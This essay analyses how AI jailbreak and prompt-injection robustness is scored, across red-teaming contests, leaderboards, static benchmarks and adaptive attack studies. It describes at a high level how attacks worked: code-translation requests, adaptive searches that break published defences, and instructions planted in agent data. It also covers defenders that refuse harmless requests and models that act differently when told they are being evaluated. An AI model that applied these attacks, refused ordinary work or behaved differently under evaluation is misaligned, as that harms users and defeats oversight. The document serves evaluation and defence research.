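The most direct use of Elo for jailbreaking is RedTeam Arena, a website that LMSYS launched in 2024 with the jailbreaker known as Pliny and an online community called BASI. In its first game, Bad Words, the player has 60 seconds to make a randomly chosen model output a randomly chosen rude phrase.

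Some phrases are harder to elicit than others, so the rating has to separate the phrase from the model. LMSYS treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and phrase. With $a_i$ for the player's rating, $d_j$ for the model's and $r_k$ for the phrase's, all in log-odds units, the player's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i} + e^{d_j + r_k}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_{ijk} = a_i - d_j - r_k.$$

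LMSYS calls this "Extended Elo". Suppose a player rated 1500 Elo points faces a model rated 1000 and a phrase rated 600. The model and phrase add up to 1600, so the player has a 36% chance of winning. If the player wins and K is 32, the player's rating rises by about 20 points to 1520, while the model's falls to 980 and the phrase's to 580. The model and phrase lose the same amount because one match can't show which of them was weak. Later matches in other combinations correct any error this introduces.

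Extended Elo needs fewer matches than ordinary Elo because it rates models and phrases separately. With 20 models and 500 phrases, ordinary Elo would treat the 10,000 combinations as separate opponents, each needing its own matches. Extended Elo estimates only 520 ratings, one for each model and each phrase, and every round with a given phrase helps rate that phrase for all 20 models.

The saving depends on additivity, the assumption that a hard phrase is harder by the same amount for every model. This assumption would fail for a model trained to avoid slurs but not swear words. A similar assumption failed in the office tasks of Jain and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 was far safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on one task and far less safe on another.

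Drawing the model at random is a strength, because players can't choose their opponents and every model meets a similar mix of people. It is less clear that the game measures robustness. Saying a rude word does little harm, and a one-minute limit favours quick typists with a ready-made trick. A model that is bad at following unusual instructions could also earn a high rating. LMSYS doesn't present the rating as a safety score, and says that easily persuaded models "are not worse: they are just more controllable". The published formula also counts a forfeited round as a win for the player. Unless the description is mistaken, players could gain points by giving up.

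LMSYS promised to release RedTeam Arena's data and a paper on the method, but neither seems to have appeared. Its chatbot leaderboard later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. When LMArena announced the company, it listed three newer arenas it was building, for web development, code repositories and search, but not RedTeam Arena. The launch post is still online as Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, which still describes the data release as a plan but no longer includes the formula. Without the match records, outsiders can't check whether the ratings predicted anything.

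### Counting broken defences at SaTML

Other contests have ranked players without Elo. In the 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams hid a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions and protected it with further instructions and filters. Other teams then tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best defence was the one that the fewest teams broke, and that the best attacker extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts.

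Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once. Every defence therefore failed by a worst-case standard, and the defences differed only in how many teams broke them.

That number counts a team that never tried a defence as one that failed to break it. The 65 attacking teams and 44 defences make 2,860 possible pairings, but teams tried only 1,186 of them. Counting an untried defence as a survival is reasonable if the team skipped it because it looked too hard, but if the team ran out of time or credit, the defence was lucky. A fitted rating would ignore the untried pairings, which avoids rewarding luck but also loses any information in the teams' decisions to skip a defence.

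Ratings also depend heavily on what counts as one match. Attackers succeeded in 4% of their 137,063 chats, but in 51% of the attacker-defence pairings they tried. Counting each pairing as a match, instead of each chat, would raise typical attackers by roughly 560 Elo points relative to typical defences.

Two of the three winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, were also among the three winning attack teams. Many participants correctly guessed that other teams would build defences like their own. All three winning defences, for instance, planted decoy secrets, which strong attackers learned to recognise and discard. As with the poker programs, results from a contest among similar designs are weak evidence of how any of them would do against an unfamiliar attack.

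### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon's 2025 contest was closer to a designed experiment. Amazon gave five university teams the same coding model to protect and had five others build automated attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues) describes a series of tournaments in which every attacker met every defender in 200 conversations of up to five prompts each. Amazon ranked the two sides separately. Each attacker's score was its average success rate against the five defenders, reduced if its successful attacks were too alike.

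An attack succeeded if an automatic code analyser found a security flaw in the defender's code. If it found none, three human experts judged whether the defender had helped with a malicious request, which also counted as a success. To save the experts from checking every program, any code given in reply to a malicious request counted as a success, even if harmless.

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, published one attacking team's results from the second tournament. Their attacker succeeded in 66% of conversations with one defender and 15.5% with another, a gap of about 410 Elo points. A planning program chose among several kinds of attack and shifted towards whatever was working, so the mix differed between defenders. Two of the other defenders show what the overall rates hide:

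| Kind of attack | Defender 2 broken | Defender 3 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a harmless coding request | 7 of 32 (22%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Asking to complete code | 12 of 42 (29%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Asking to translate code | 12 of 74 (16%) | 80 of 127 (63%) |
| All attacks | 23.5% | 47.5% |

Overall, Defender 2 was about 190 Elo points safer than Defender 3. It led by about 380 points on code translation and was slightly behind on the other two kinds of attack. Those small deficits could easily be chance, so they don't prove that the ranking reverses. However, the additivity test on the first and third rows gives 2.5, about 3.6 standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to be luck even allowing for the many pairs of defenders and attacks one could compare. Defender 3 was specifically weak against code translation, and a single rating would make it look weaker against every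 kind of attack.

Over three tournaments, the team's score went from 27.8% to 34.9% and then to 12.3%. The final drop equals about 230 Elo points, but the attacker probably hadn't got worse, because the team had kept refining its attacks. Horal and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger defenders. Nobody reports running the old attacker against the new defenders, so the scores can't show how much either side improved.

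The three scores also combine two trends. The code analyser accounted for 10.8, 28.7 and 7.8 points, which leaves roughly 17, 6 and 4.5 points from the human judges, who looked for help with malicious requests. The team's best result therefore came mostly from defenders writing insecure code, while its success at getting malicious help seems to have fallen from each tournament to the next.

### Security Arena and Gray Swan

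In Security Arena, a contest that Jain and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, all teams used the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and wrote the instructions, memory handling and output checks around it. Including the organisers' own entries, 22 attackers and 21 defenders played 18,422 matches on 21 office tasks.

Attackers broke the safest defender in 5.7% of its matches and the weakest in 32.2%. The safest defender often crashed, but the second safest, which they broke in 8.5% of its matches, was still about 280 Elo points ahead of the weakest. That lead is nearly twice Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks, although the attackers were different.

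Defences built on the same model also tended to fail on the same tasks. The performance of the organisers' basic defender across tasks correlated at 0.95 with the average performance of the other 20 defenders. A formula like Extended Elo, with one rating per defender and one per task, may therefore suit a contest like this better than it suits a comparison of models from different companies.

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to jailbreak AI models for cash prizes. In spring 2025, players attacked 22 AI agents over four weekly waves. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks models by successful attacks ("breaks") per conversation, from 1.45% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.48% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Players score once for each harmful behaviour they draw out of each model. Five players tied at 924, apparently the maximum,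 so Gray Swan ranked them by speed.

For each model, at least one player broke it on all the behaviours in a wave, so a worst-case score would again rank the models equal. The time to a complete break varied, but not consistently. In the first wave, the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost four days longer to break completely than Llama 3.3 70B. In the fourth wave, it was the sixth model to be completely broken, although it had the second-lowest break rate overall. The prize for a complete break was the same for every model, so these times partly reflect which model the best players attacked first.

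Some of Gray Swan's other contests rank models by the raw number of breaks. On the *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-4o is last of five with 1,933 breaks, and its o1 is second with 1,170. But GPT-4o was tested in 28,181 conversations and o1 in only 16,584. Ranked by breaks per conversation, GPT-4o would be second, at 6.9%, and o1 third, at 7.1%. The *Dangerous Reasoning Leaderboard* also uses raw counts, though the number of conversations per model ranged from 45,000 to 121,000.

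### Crashes, draws and undeserved credit

In 838 of Security Arena's matches, the defender crashed, timed out or returned an error. The contest's records counted these as wins for the attacker, whereas the published analysis leaves them out. Two defenders, T10 and T21, accounted for most of the crashes, and their results depend heavily on the rule:

| Crashed matches count as | T10 broken | T21 broken | Spread among all defenders |
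|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.7% | 14.6% | 26.5 points |
| Survived | about 3% | about 9% | 29.4 points |
| Broken | about 53% | about 46% | 44.7 points |

T10 is the best of the 21 defenders under the first two rules and the worst under the third. A crash reveals no secrets, so calling it a successful attack exaggerates the damage. But leaving crashes out assumes that T10 would have done equally well in the half of its matches that it didn't finish, and a defence that crashes half the time is of little use. A buyer would learn more from seeing the crash rate beside the attack success rate than from any of the three rankings.

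Reliability can also decide contests between much larger systems. *SoK* (2026) analyses the 143-hour final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which automated systems find and repair software bugs. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4. Most of the score gap came from differences in system stability, because several rivals stalled or nearly stopped partway through.

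Draws make ratings hard to interpret in contests where each team attacks and defends at once. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), 46 teams of AI agents played 23 hacking matches. Only 13 teams got into their opponent's system, and only one gained full control. Points for attacking were therefore close to zero, while points for keeping services running varied widely, so the totals mainly reflected uptime. When neither side breaks into the other's system, the natural result is a draw, which Elo scores as half a win each, whether both sides defended well or both attacked badly. Contests with separate roles avoid draws by giving the defender the win whenever an attack fails, but the defender then gets credit even if the attack failed because the attacker was incompetent.

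A defender may also owe most of its success to the model it protects. Shen and colleagues built ACEA, an arena where any attacker can face any filter in front of a shared target model. ACEA's minimal filter scored 100% because the model refused every request unaided. The researchers therefore added an "attributed defence rate", which counts only the rounds in which the filter blocked or changed something. The minimal filter scored zero by that count, while another team's filter, which blocked all six attacks it faced, scored 100% on both measures.

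ACEA also generates the model's reply to each blocked attack, without delivering it, to see whether the attack would have worked. This distinguishes filters that stop dangerous attacks from filters that stop weak ones. The test works only if the model behind the filter is fairly easy to break. When the defences protected one model, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, attackers succeeded at most once in 30 rounds against each of the four. When they protected the small model Ministral 3B, the two stronger defences still let nothing through, but the two weaker ones failed about two-thirds of the time.

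Thirty rounds are also too few for a stable ranking. Three runs of one pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. In an early version of ACEA, the two sides' scores in a 30-round battle added up to only 27. In the three missing rounds, the model leaked confidential material that the attacker wasn't after. Shen and colleagues now grade these leaks separately, because they are real failures of the system but don't show that the attacker could reach its goal.

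### How players respond to the scoring

A contest that pays for every win encourages players to keep attacking the easiest target. Gray Swan pays only for the first break of each behaviour on each model. Its players held about 121,000 conversations with the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 77,000 with Llama 3.3 70B, an easier target, presumably because they finished with Llama sooner.

Whether players stop after a win can change which model appears safer. Suppose model P has two harmful behaviours, one that players can draw out in 50% of attempts and one in 1%. Model Q also has two, each with a 5% success rate. If players try every behaviour equally often, they break P in 25.5% of attempts and Q in 5%. If they instead try each behaviour only until it works, they need on average 102 attempts to draw out both behaviours on P and 40 on Q. The success rate is then about 2% for P and 5% for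 Q, so P looks safer.

Breaks per conversation on Gray Swan's leaderboard reflect effort more than the average chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning took about 69 conversations per break, and Llama 3.3 70B took about 15. These figures include failed attempts by people who gave up, so they overstate the effort a skilled attacker would need. It would be a mistake to treat each conversation as an independent Elo match, because a player who has just won has no reason to play that match again.

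Players also reuse attacks. The 137,063 chats from the SaTML contest had only 6,402 different openings when compared by their first 20 characters, and only 30% of the full opening messages were distinct. Some of this reuse is sensible testing of small changes, but players tested far fewer ideas than there were chats. Amazon's penalty for similar attacks addresses this directly. Amazon also shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament to discourage attacks tailored to one known opponent. An older secure-programming contest, *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), showed each attacking team the submissions in a random arrangement, which should keep teams from all starting with the same target.

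Another solution is to remove the players. For its public ranking, the research organisation FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines components of known jailbreaks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against its chosen models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Nobody can pick an easy target or give up early, but the test includes only attacks the toolkit can produce.

Some players may want a particular model to do well. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found, in a simulation of Chatbot Arena without protection against bots, that about a thousand votes could change the ranking. A jailbreak is harder to fake than a vote if an automatic check decides the winner, but anyone can lose on purpose. If Elo ratings are updated after each match, a player can raise the favoured model's rating by creating new accounts, each with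 a starting rating, and losing to it. A Bradley–Terry fit is harder to manipulate this way, because losses by an account that never wins don't affect the model's rating. The cheat would have to beat other models honestly and lose only to the favoured one.

Companies can influence a ranking by choosing which version of a model to enter. In 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to win human votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the publicly available version to the site. A company could similarly enter a heavily guarded model in a jailbreak contest and sell a less guarded one.

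Private testing would give a company a subtler advantage if it could publish only its best result. If it tested ten equally robust versions, and each rating had a standard error of 30 Elo points, the best rating would be about 46 points too high on average, purely by chance. The organiser could avoid this bias by discarding that rating and rating the chosen version on new matches.

### Defenders that refuse everything

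RedTeam Arena's formula has no term for usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would top its list of models. Most other organisers anticipated this and also test defenders on harmless requests.

The SaTML competition set a pass mark for usefulness, and organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences after checking that they still answered ordinary prompts. This keeps the attack results easy to interpret, but it gives teams no reason to make their defences more useful than the minimum.

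Amazon instead lowered a defender's score "aggressively" if it became less useful than the original model. Teams then have to keep improving both robustness and usefulness, but the combined score no longer predicts the result of any match. If the two were simply multiplied, for instance, a defender that stops 95% of attacks and keeps 90% of its usefulness would score 85.5%, slightly ahead of one that stops 85% and keeps all of its usefulness. A reader couldn't tell from these scores that the first lets through a third as many attacks. Horal and colleagues also found that defenders often refused harmless prompts despite the penalty.

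Security Arena reported usefulness separately from security, and its results show that a defender can do well on both. Defender T12 allowed only 8.5% of attacks and gave a helpful answer on every harmless topic within three tries. T13 was almost as secure, allowing 8.8% of attacks, but failed on about 8% of harmless topics even with three tries. Across all the teams, security and usefulness were almost uncorrelated. However, the harmless questions came from the practice tasks, and many of the answers came from earlier versions of the defenders, so the finding may not hold for the final systems.

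Gray Swan paid 20 players $500 each for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused, but it doesn't count those reports when ranking the models. In Amazon's 2026 Nova challenge, attacking teams also had to build bots that ask the defenders for ordinary programming help, and both sides' rankings depend partly on whether the resulting software works. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* says attacking teams earn points for making these bots behave like real people. A defender in such a contest can't improve its position by refusing everyone, and more natural bots make it harder to recognise the harmless users and treat everyone else as an attacker.

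## Static jailbreak tests compared with attackers who adapt

A contest's ratings depend on who took part and which models they chose to attack. A static benchmark gives every model the same prompts, so attackers can't pick easy targets, but they also can't adapt their prompts to the model.

### How a static benchmark works

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all from 2024, are typical static jailbreak tests. Each combines a list of harmful requests with a method for grading replies. Researchers send the requests, either as written or wrapped in jailbreaks, and report the share that succeed. HarmBench has 400 text requests, of which about 200 are direct, 100 come with a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. StrongREJECT also grades how useful a reply would be, because some jailbreaks produce answers that sound compliant but contain nothing an attacker could use.

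HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, uses two language models as judges to score each reply to a HarmBench prompt on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed its results for 81 models and counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. The average pass rate was 67% on HarmBench, but 92% to 94% on three other sets of harmful requests. Almost every model passes almost every prompt in those three sets, so those sets barely distinguish between models.

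The industry consortium MLCommons measures how often each system responds unsafely to ordinary hazardous prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures the increase, which it calls the Resilience Gap. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 points.

Equal gaps can reflect very different changes. A system whose failure rate rises from 1% to 8.6% has become about nine times as likely to fail, a shift of nearly 390 Elo points, while a rise from 40% to 47.6% is a shift of only about 55 points. Some systems in the MLCommons test had gaps at or below zero, meaning they failed no more often with jailbreaks than without them. A clumsy disguise could make a model more likely to refuse, but grading errors could also produce this result. MLCommons plans to investigate with a better automatic judge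 and more human grading.

### Prompts as opponents that never learn

In a static benchmark, each prompt plays a match against every model. Analysts can rate the prompts and the models with item response theory, the family of exam-scoring methods that includes the Rasch model. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. The chance that model *m* responds safely to prompt *j* is

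$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j(\theta_m - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's strength and $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty. The prompt's discrimination, $\alpha_j$, describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If every $\alpha_j$ equals 1, the log-odds of a break are $b_j - \theta_m$. This is the two-sided rating formula, with a prompt in the attacker's place.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the item response model to results from eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. The prompts' discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

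Suppose model A is one unit stronger than model B, and B has a 50% chance of passing each of two prompts. On a prompt with a discrimination of 0.5, A's chance is 62%, a lead of 87 Elo points. On a prompt with a discrimination of 3, A's chance is 95%, a lead of 521 points. A is safer against both prompts, so it still ranks above B, but no single rating gap describes its lead on both.

The ranking barely changes when analysts use this model instead of a plain pass rate. Spagliardi's group found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between the two on every benchmark. The fitted strengths do, however, spread out models that are close together near the top. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95%, and their fitted strengths ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But there is very little evidence for the upper end of that range, since a model that passes 99.9% of 1,000 prompts has failed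 only one.

One strength per model may also not be enough. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and predicted them from the rest. With one strength per model, the log loss was 0.470, or 0.322 in the best version they tried. It fell to 0.258 when they gave each model separate strengths for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and requests for copyrighted text. On some prompts, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall strength passed at different rates. Most of these differences disappeared when they compared models with equal strength on that kind of request.

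Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models across eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. They call one of the three "refusal strictness". Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

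Item response theory can also shorten a test. A program chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier results, preferring prompts that clearly separate stronger models from weaker ones and that the model has about an even chance of passing. About ten such prompts closely reproduced the rankings on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This method is called adaptive testing, but unlike an adaptive attacker, the program only picks from existing prompts. It can estimate the static score with few prompts, but it can't find new attacks.

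### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, which used up to 800 queries, a language model rewrote earlier attempts and a second model graded how close each had come to succeeding. Another version also retrained the attacking model on its scores.

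Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of them, one that marks the text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. The adaptive search succeeded against both over 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still failed 71% of the time.

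Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. The researchers ran both AgentDojo's fixed attack and their own search on four models, testing each model with no added defence and with each of seven defences. The table groups the 32 combinations by how often the fixed attack succeeded, and its averages are calculated from the published rates.

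| ASR of the fixed attack | Combinations | Average ASR of the search | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 69% | 47–89% |
| 1–6% | 7 | 89% | 61–99% |
| 15–35% | 13 | 95% | 82–100% |

Combinations that the fixed attack broke more often also tended to do worse against the adaptive search, although part of this pattern comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which accounts for eight of the twelve combinations in the first row. But a score of 0% was a poor sign of safety. Those twelve all scored 0% against the fixed attack, yet the best and worst of them were about 380 Elo points apart under the adaptive search.

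Some comparisons reversed under the search. The fixed attack succeeded 33% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B with Google's Model Armor filter, and 1% of the time against MetaSecAlign with the text-marking defence. The search succeeded 82% of the time against the first combination and 99% against the second, so the combination that had looked much safer was weaker against the search.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. Together, they broke all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the participants because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

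Counting every submission as a match would have made a model's rating lower with a protective filter than without one. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it, a difference of about 190 Elo points. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Players who had already won the unprotected challenge may have reused their prompts on the protected one.

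### Learning from failures or just trying again

Adaptive attackers usually get more tries than a fixed prompt, and more tries can raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without any jailbreak and collected 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about as many tries, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but several of those methods may have done no better than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

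Jain and colleagues found that, on three of their office tasks, attackers won only when they could learn from earlier attempts. Attackers that could see those attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 matches. The same attacking models won none of 36 without this history, although they still had 15 tries per match.

In the main experiment, Jain's group recorded the round in which each attack first succeeded, so they could calculate the success rate for shorter matches too:

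| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have made all three models look almost unbreakable. The attackers' chance of success per round rose from 0.3% in the first round to about 1.7% in the second and third, once they had seen how the defender replied. It then fell to about 0.5% in the last five rounds. If it stayed at that level, about 18% of attacks would succeed within 30 rounds, compared with 11% within 15. The first-round rates are low partly because Jain and colleagues tuned the tasks so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

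### Replaying attacks that worked

Many static benchmarks start as a collection of attacks that worked on some model. To test how well such attacks transfer to other models, Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each three times against all three models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials on the model where the sequence had first worked, but in only 12% on the others.

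About a third of the attacks failed when replayed on the original model, which shows how much luck had contributed to their success. OpenAI's test on nine frozen defenders did not include this check. The success rate dropped much more on other models, which shows that many attacks were specific to their target.

The success rates also depended on which model the attackers had originally broken:

| Attacks found against | Opus 4.6 broken | GPT-5.4 broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro broken |
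|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

A static benchmark built from the first row would rank Opus last, while one built from the second or third row would rank it first. The first two rows come from only 12 attack sequences each, so the rates are uncertain. Still, a company whose model supplied the attacks for a benchmark could reasonably object to its score, even if every attack and verdict is genuine.

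### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agents

Man and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and on FORK-World, their own set of scenarios with an adaptive attacker. The table shows attack success rates against agents without a guardrail.

| Agent | AgentDojo | FORK-World |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32.7% | 95.0% |

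AgentDojo and FORK-World differ in more than whether the attacker adapts. AgentDojo's attacker gets one attempt, while FORK-World's gets five and succeeds if any of them works. FORK-World's attacker can rewrite the user's message before the agent sees it, as well as the data the agent reads. FORK-World also includes scenarios from two other benchmarks.

The five attempts don't explain much by themselves, because five independent tries, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 0.5% of the time. The ability to rewrite the user's message could explain a lot more, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of adaptation.

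The static test did better at comparing guardrails on the weakest agent, Qwen3-Next-80B. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time without a guardrail and 31.9%, 14.3% and 5.3% of the time with three existing guardrails. On FORK-World, the rates for the same three were 92.7%, 90.1% and 54.6%, which puts them in the same order. The best of the three, TS-Guard, scored about 375 Elo points higher than no guardrail on AgentDojo and 480 higher on FORK-World. The static test therefore gave a fair idea of the relative improvement, although attacks on TS-Guard succeeded about ten times as often when the attacker could adapt. For the two stronger agents, every rate on AgentDojo was 0.2% or lower, which left almost nothing to compare.

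### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same thing and estimate it accurately. Estimating the same thing requires the same definition of success, mix of harmful goals, and conditions, such as the number of tries and what the attacker can control. Otherwise the comparison is like judging two drugs by two-year survival on one and three-year survival on the other. By this standard, the difference between AgentDojo and FORK-World doesn't measure the effect of adaptation.

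Even the number of turns in a conversation can change what a test measures. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking of models based on one kind of attack could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

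The choice of requests can make a rate inaccurate. Chouldechova's group examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found many that a model could answer without breaking any rule, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of ten requests about political activities and clearly allowed answering two. They considered the other seven borderline. In a rating system, a harmless question that every model answers would look like an extremely strong attacker.

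Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when real breaks are rare. If a judge recognises a share *t* of real breaks and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe replies, a true success rate *p* will on average appear as

$$tp + f(1 - p).$$

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of breaks and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. Defenders with true break rates of 1% and 0.1% will appear to have rates of about 2.9% and 2.1%. These errors shrink the measured gap between them from about 400 Elo points to under 60. More matches won't help, because the judge will keep making the same errors. An organiser could instead have people check every apparent break, which is practical when there are few of them.

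Ratings have all these problems too. An analyst can fit them to results from matches with different budgets, definitions of success or judges, and the output will not show that the matches differed.

### Ratings for a stated budget

In a static benchmark, every model faces every prompt, so plain skill ratings rank the models in the same order as pass rates. The ratings also contain no information about attacks that aren't in the benchmark. Ratings can fix the problem of outdated prompts only if the attackers adapt to the defenders. Even then, a rating describes robustness only for the budget the attackers had.

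Jain's results show how the number of rounds an attacker gets could change which model ranks higher. With three rounds, GPT-5.4 is about 95 Elo points ahead of Opus 4.6. With 15 rounds, Opus is 35 points ahead. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a user could not tell from a 15-round rating which model was safer against an attacker who gives up after three.

A curve of attack success rate against budget shows this directly, along with differences that a single-try test can't detect. Suppose 20% of harmful requests always work on model P and the rest never do, while on model Q every request works 20% of the time. Both have a single-try success rate of 20%. After 50 tries per request, P's rate is still 20%, but Q's is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in Llama 2. Making its replies more random left the single-try rate near 20%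 over most settings but raised the chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

The curve still depends on the attacker. Nasr's search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. The researchers suspect that several searches in parallel would have found more, so the curve may flatten because this search got stuck, not because attackers can do no better.

A single figure for the effort needed to first break a model is easier to read than a curve, but it can leave out the hardest cases. In Nasr's tests, the median number of queries before a first success was 13 for an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with a defence called MELON. These medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke. For GPT-5 Mini with MELON, that was 29% of scenarios, so the typical effort was higher than 110 queries.

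Query counts also don't compare well between human and automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated attacks often make far more attempts than people do but may still take less time. Hours of expert work would be a natural measure for human attackers, but published figures are hard to find. Both kinds of attack can be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Unlike an Elo rating, a cost like this is meaningful without reference to other models, although a cheaper method could suddenly make it out of date.

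### Where static tests are better

A static test measures a model's attack success rate, which is the share of a known set of prompts that drew unsafe replies. This figure is absolute, so adding other models to the leaderboard doesn't change it. Anyone with the prompts and the judge can repeat the test on later models and compare the results. The comparison is useful until the attacks stop working or developers train on them, and the anchors in a rating system have the same limitation.

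Bad results on a static test are also more reliable than good ones. In Nasr's experiments, whenever the fixed attack broke a combination at least 15% of the time, the adaptive search broke it in at least 82% of scenarios. A developer whose model fails a fixed test doesn't need an adaptive test to learn that the model has a problem.

Static tests take little enough computation to run after every change to a model, especially when shortened. With ten well-chosen prompts instead of hundreds, a small laboratory can check each new version during training. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark's score with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

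Fixed prompts can also reveal whether a company has changed a model without notice. Fonseca Rivera's group sent 500 selected prompts to models behind 16 commercial access points and compared the replies with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. In another test, they told models that the models were being evaluated and should be especially cautious on some prompts. The unusual pattern of passes and failures revealed at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Models trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch. Adaptive contests are poorly suited to such checks because the attackers send different prompts in every match.
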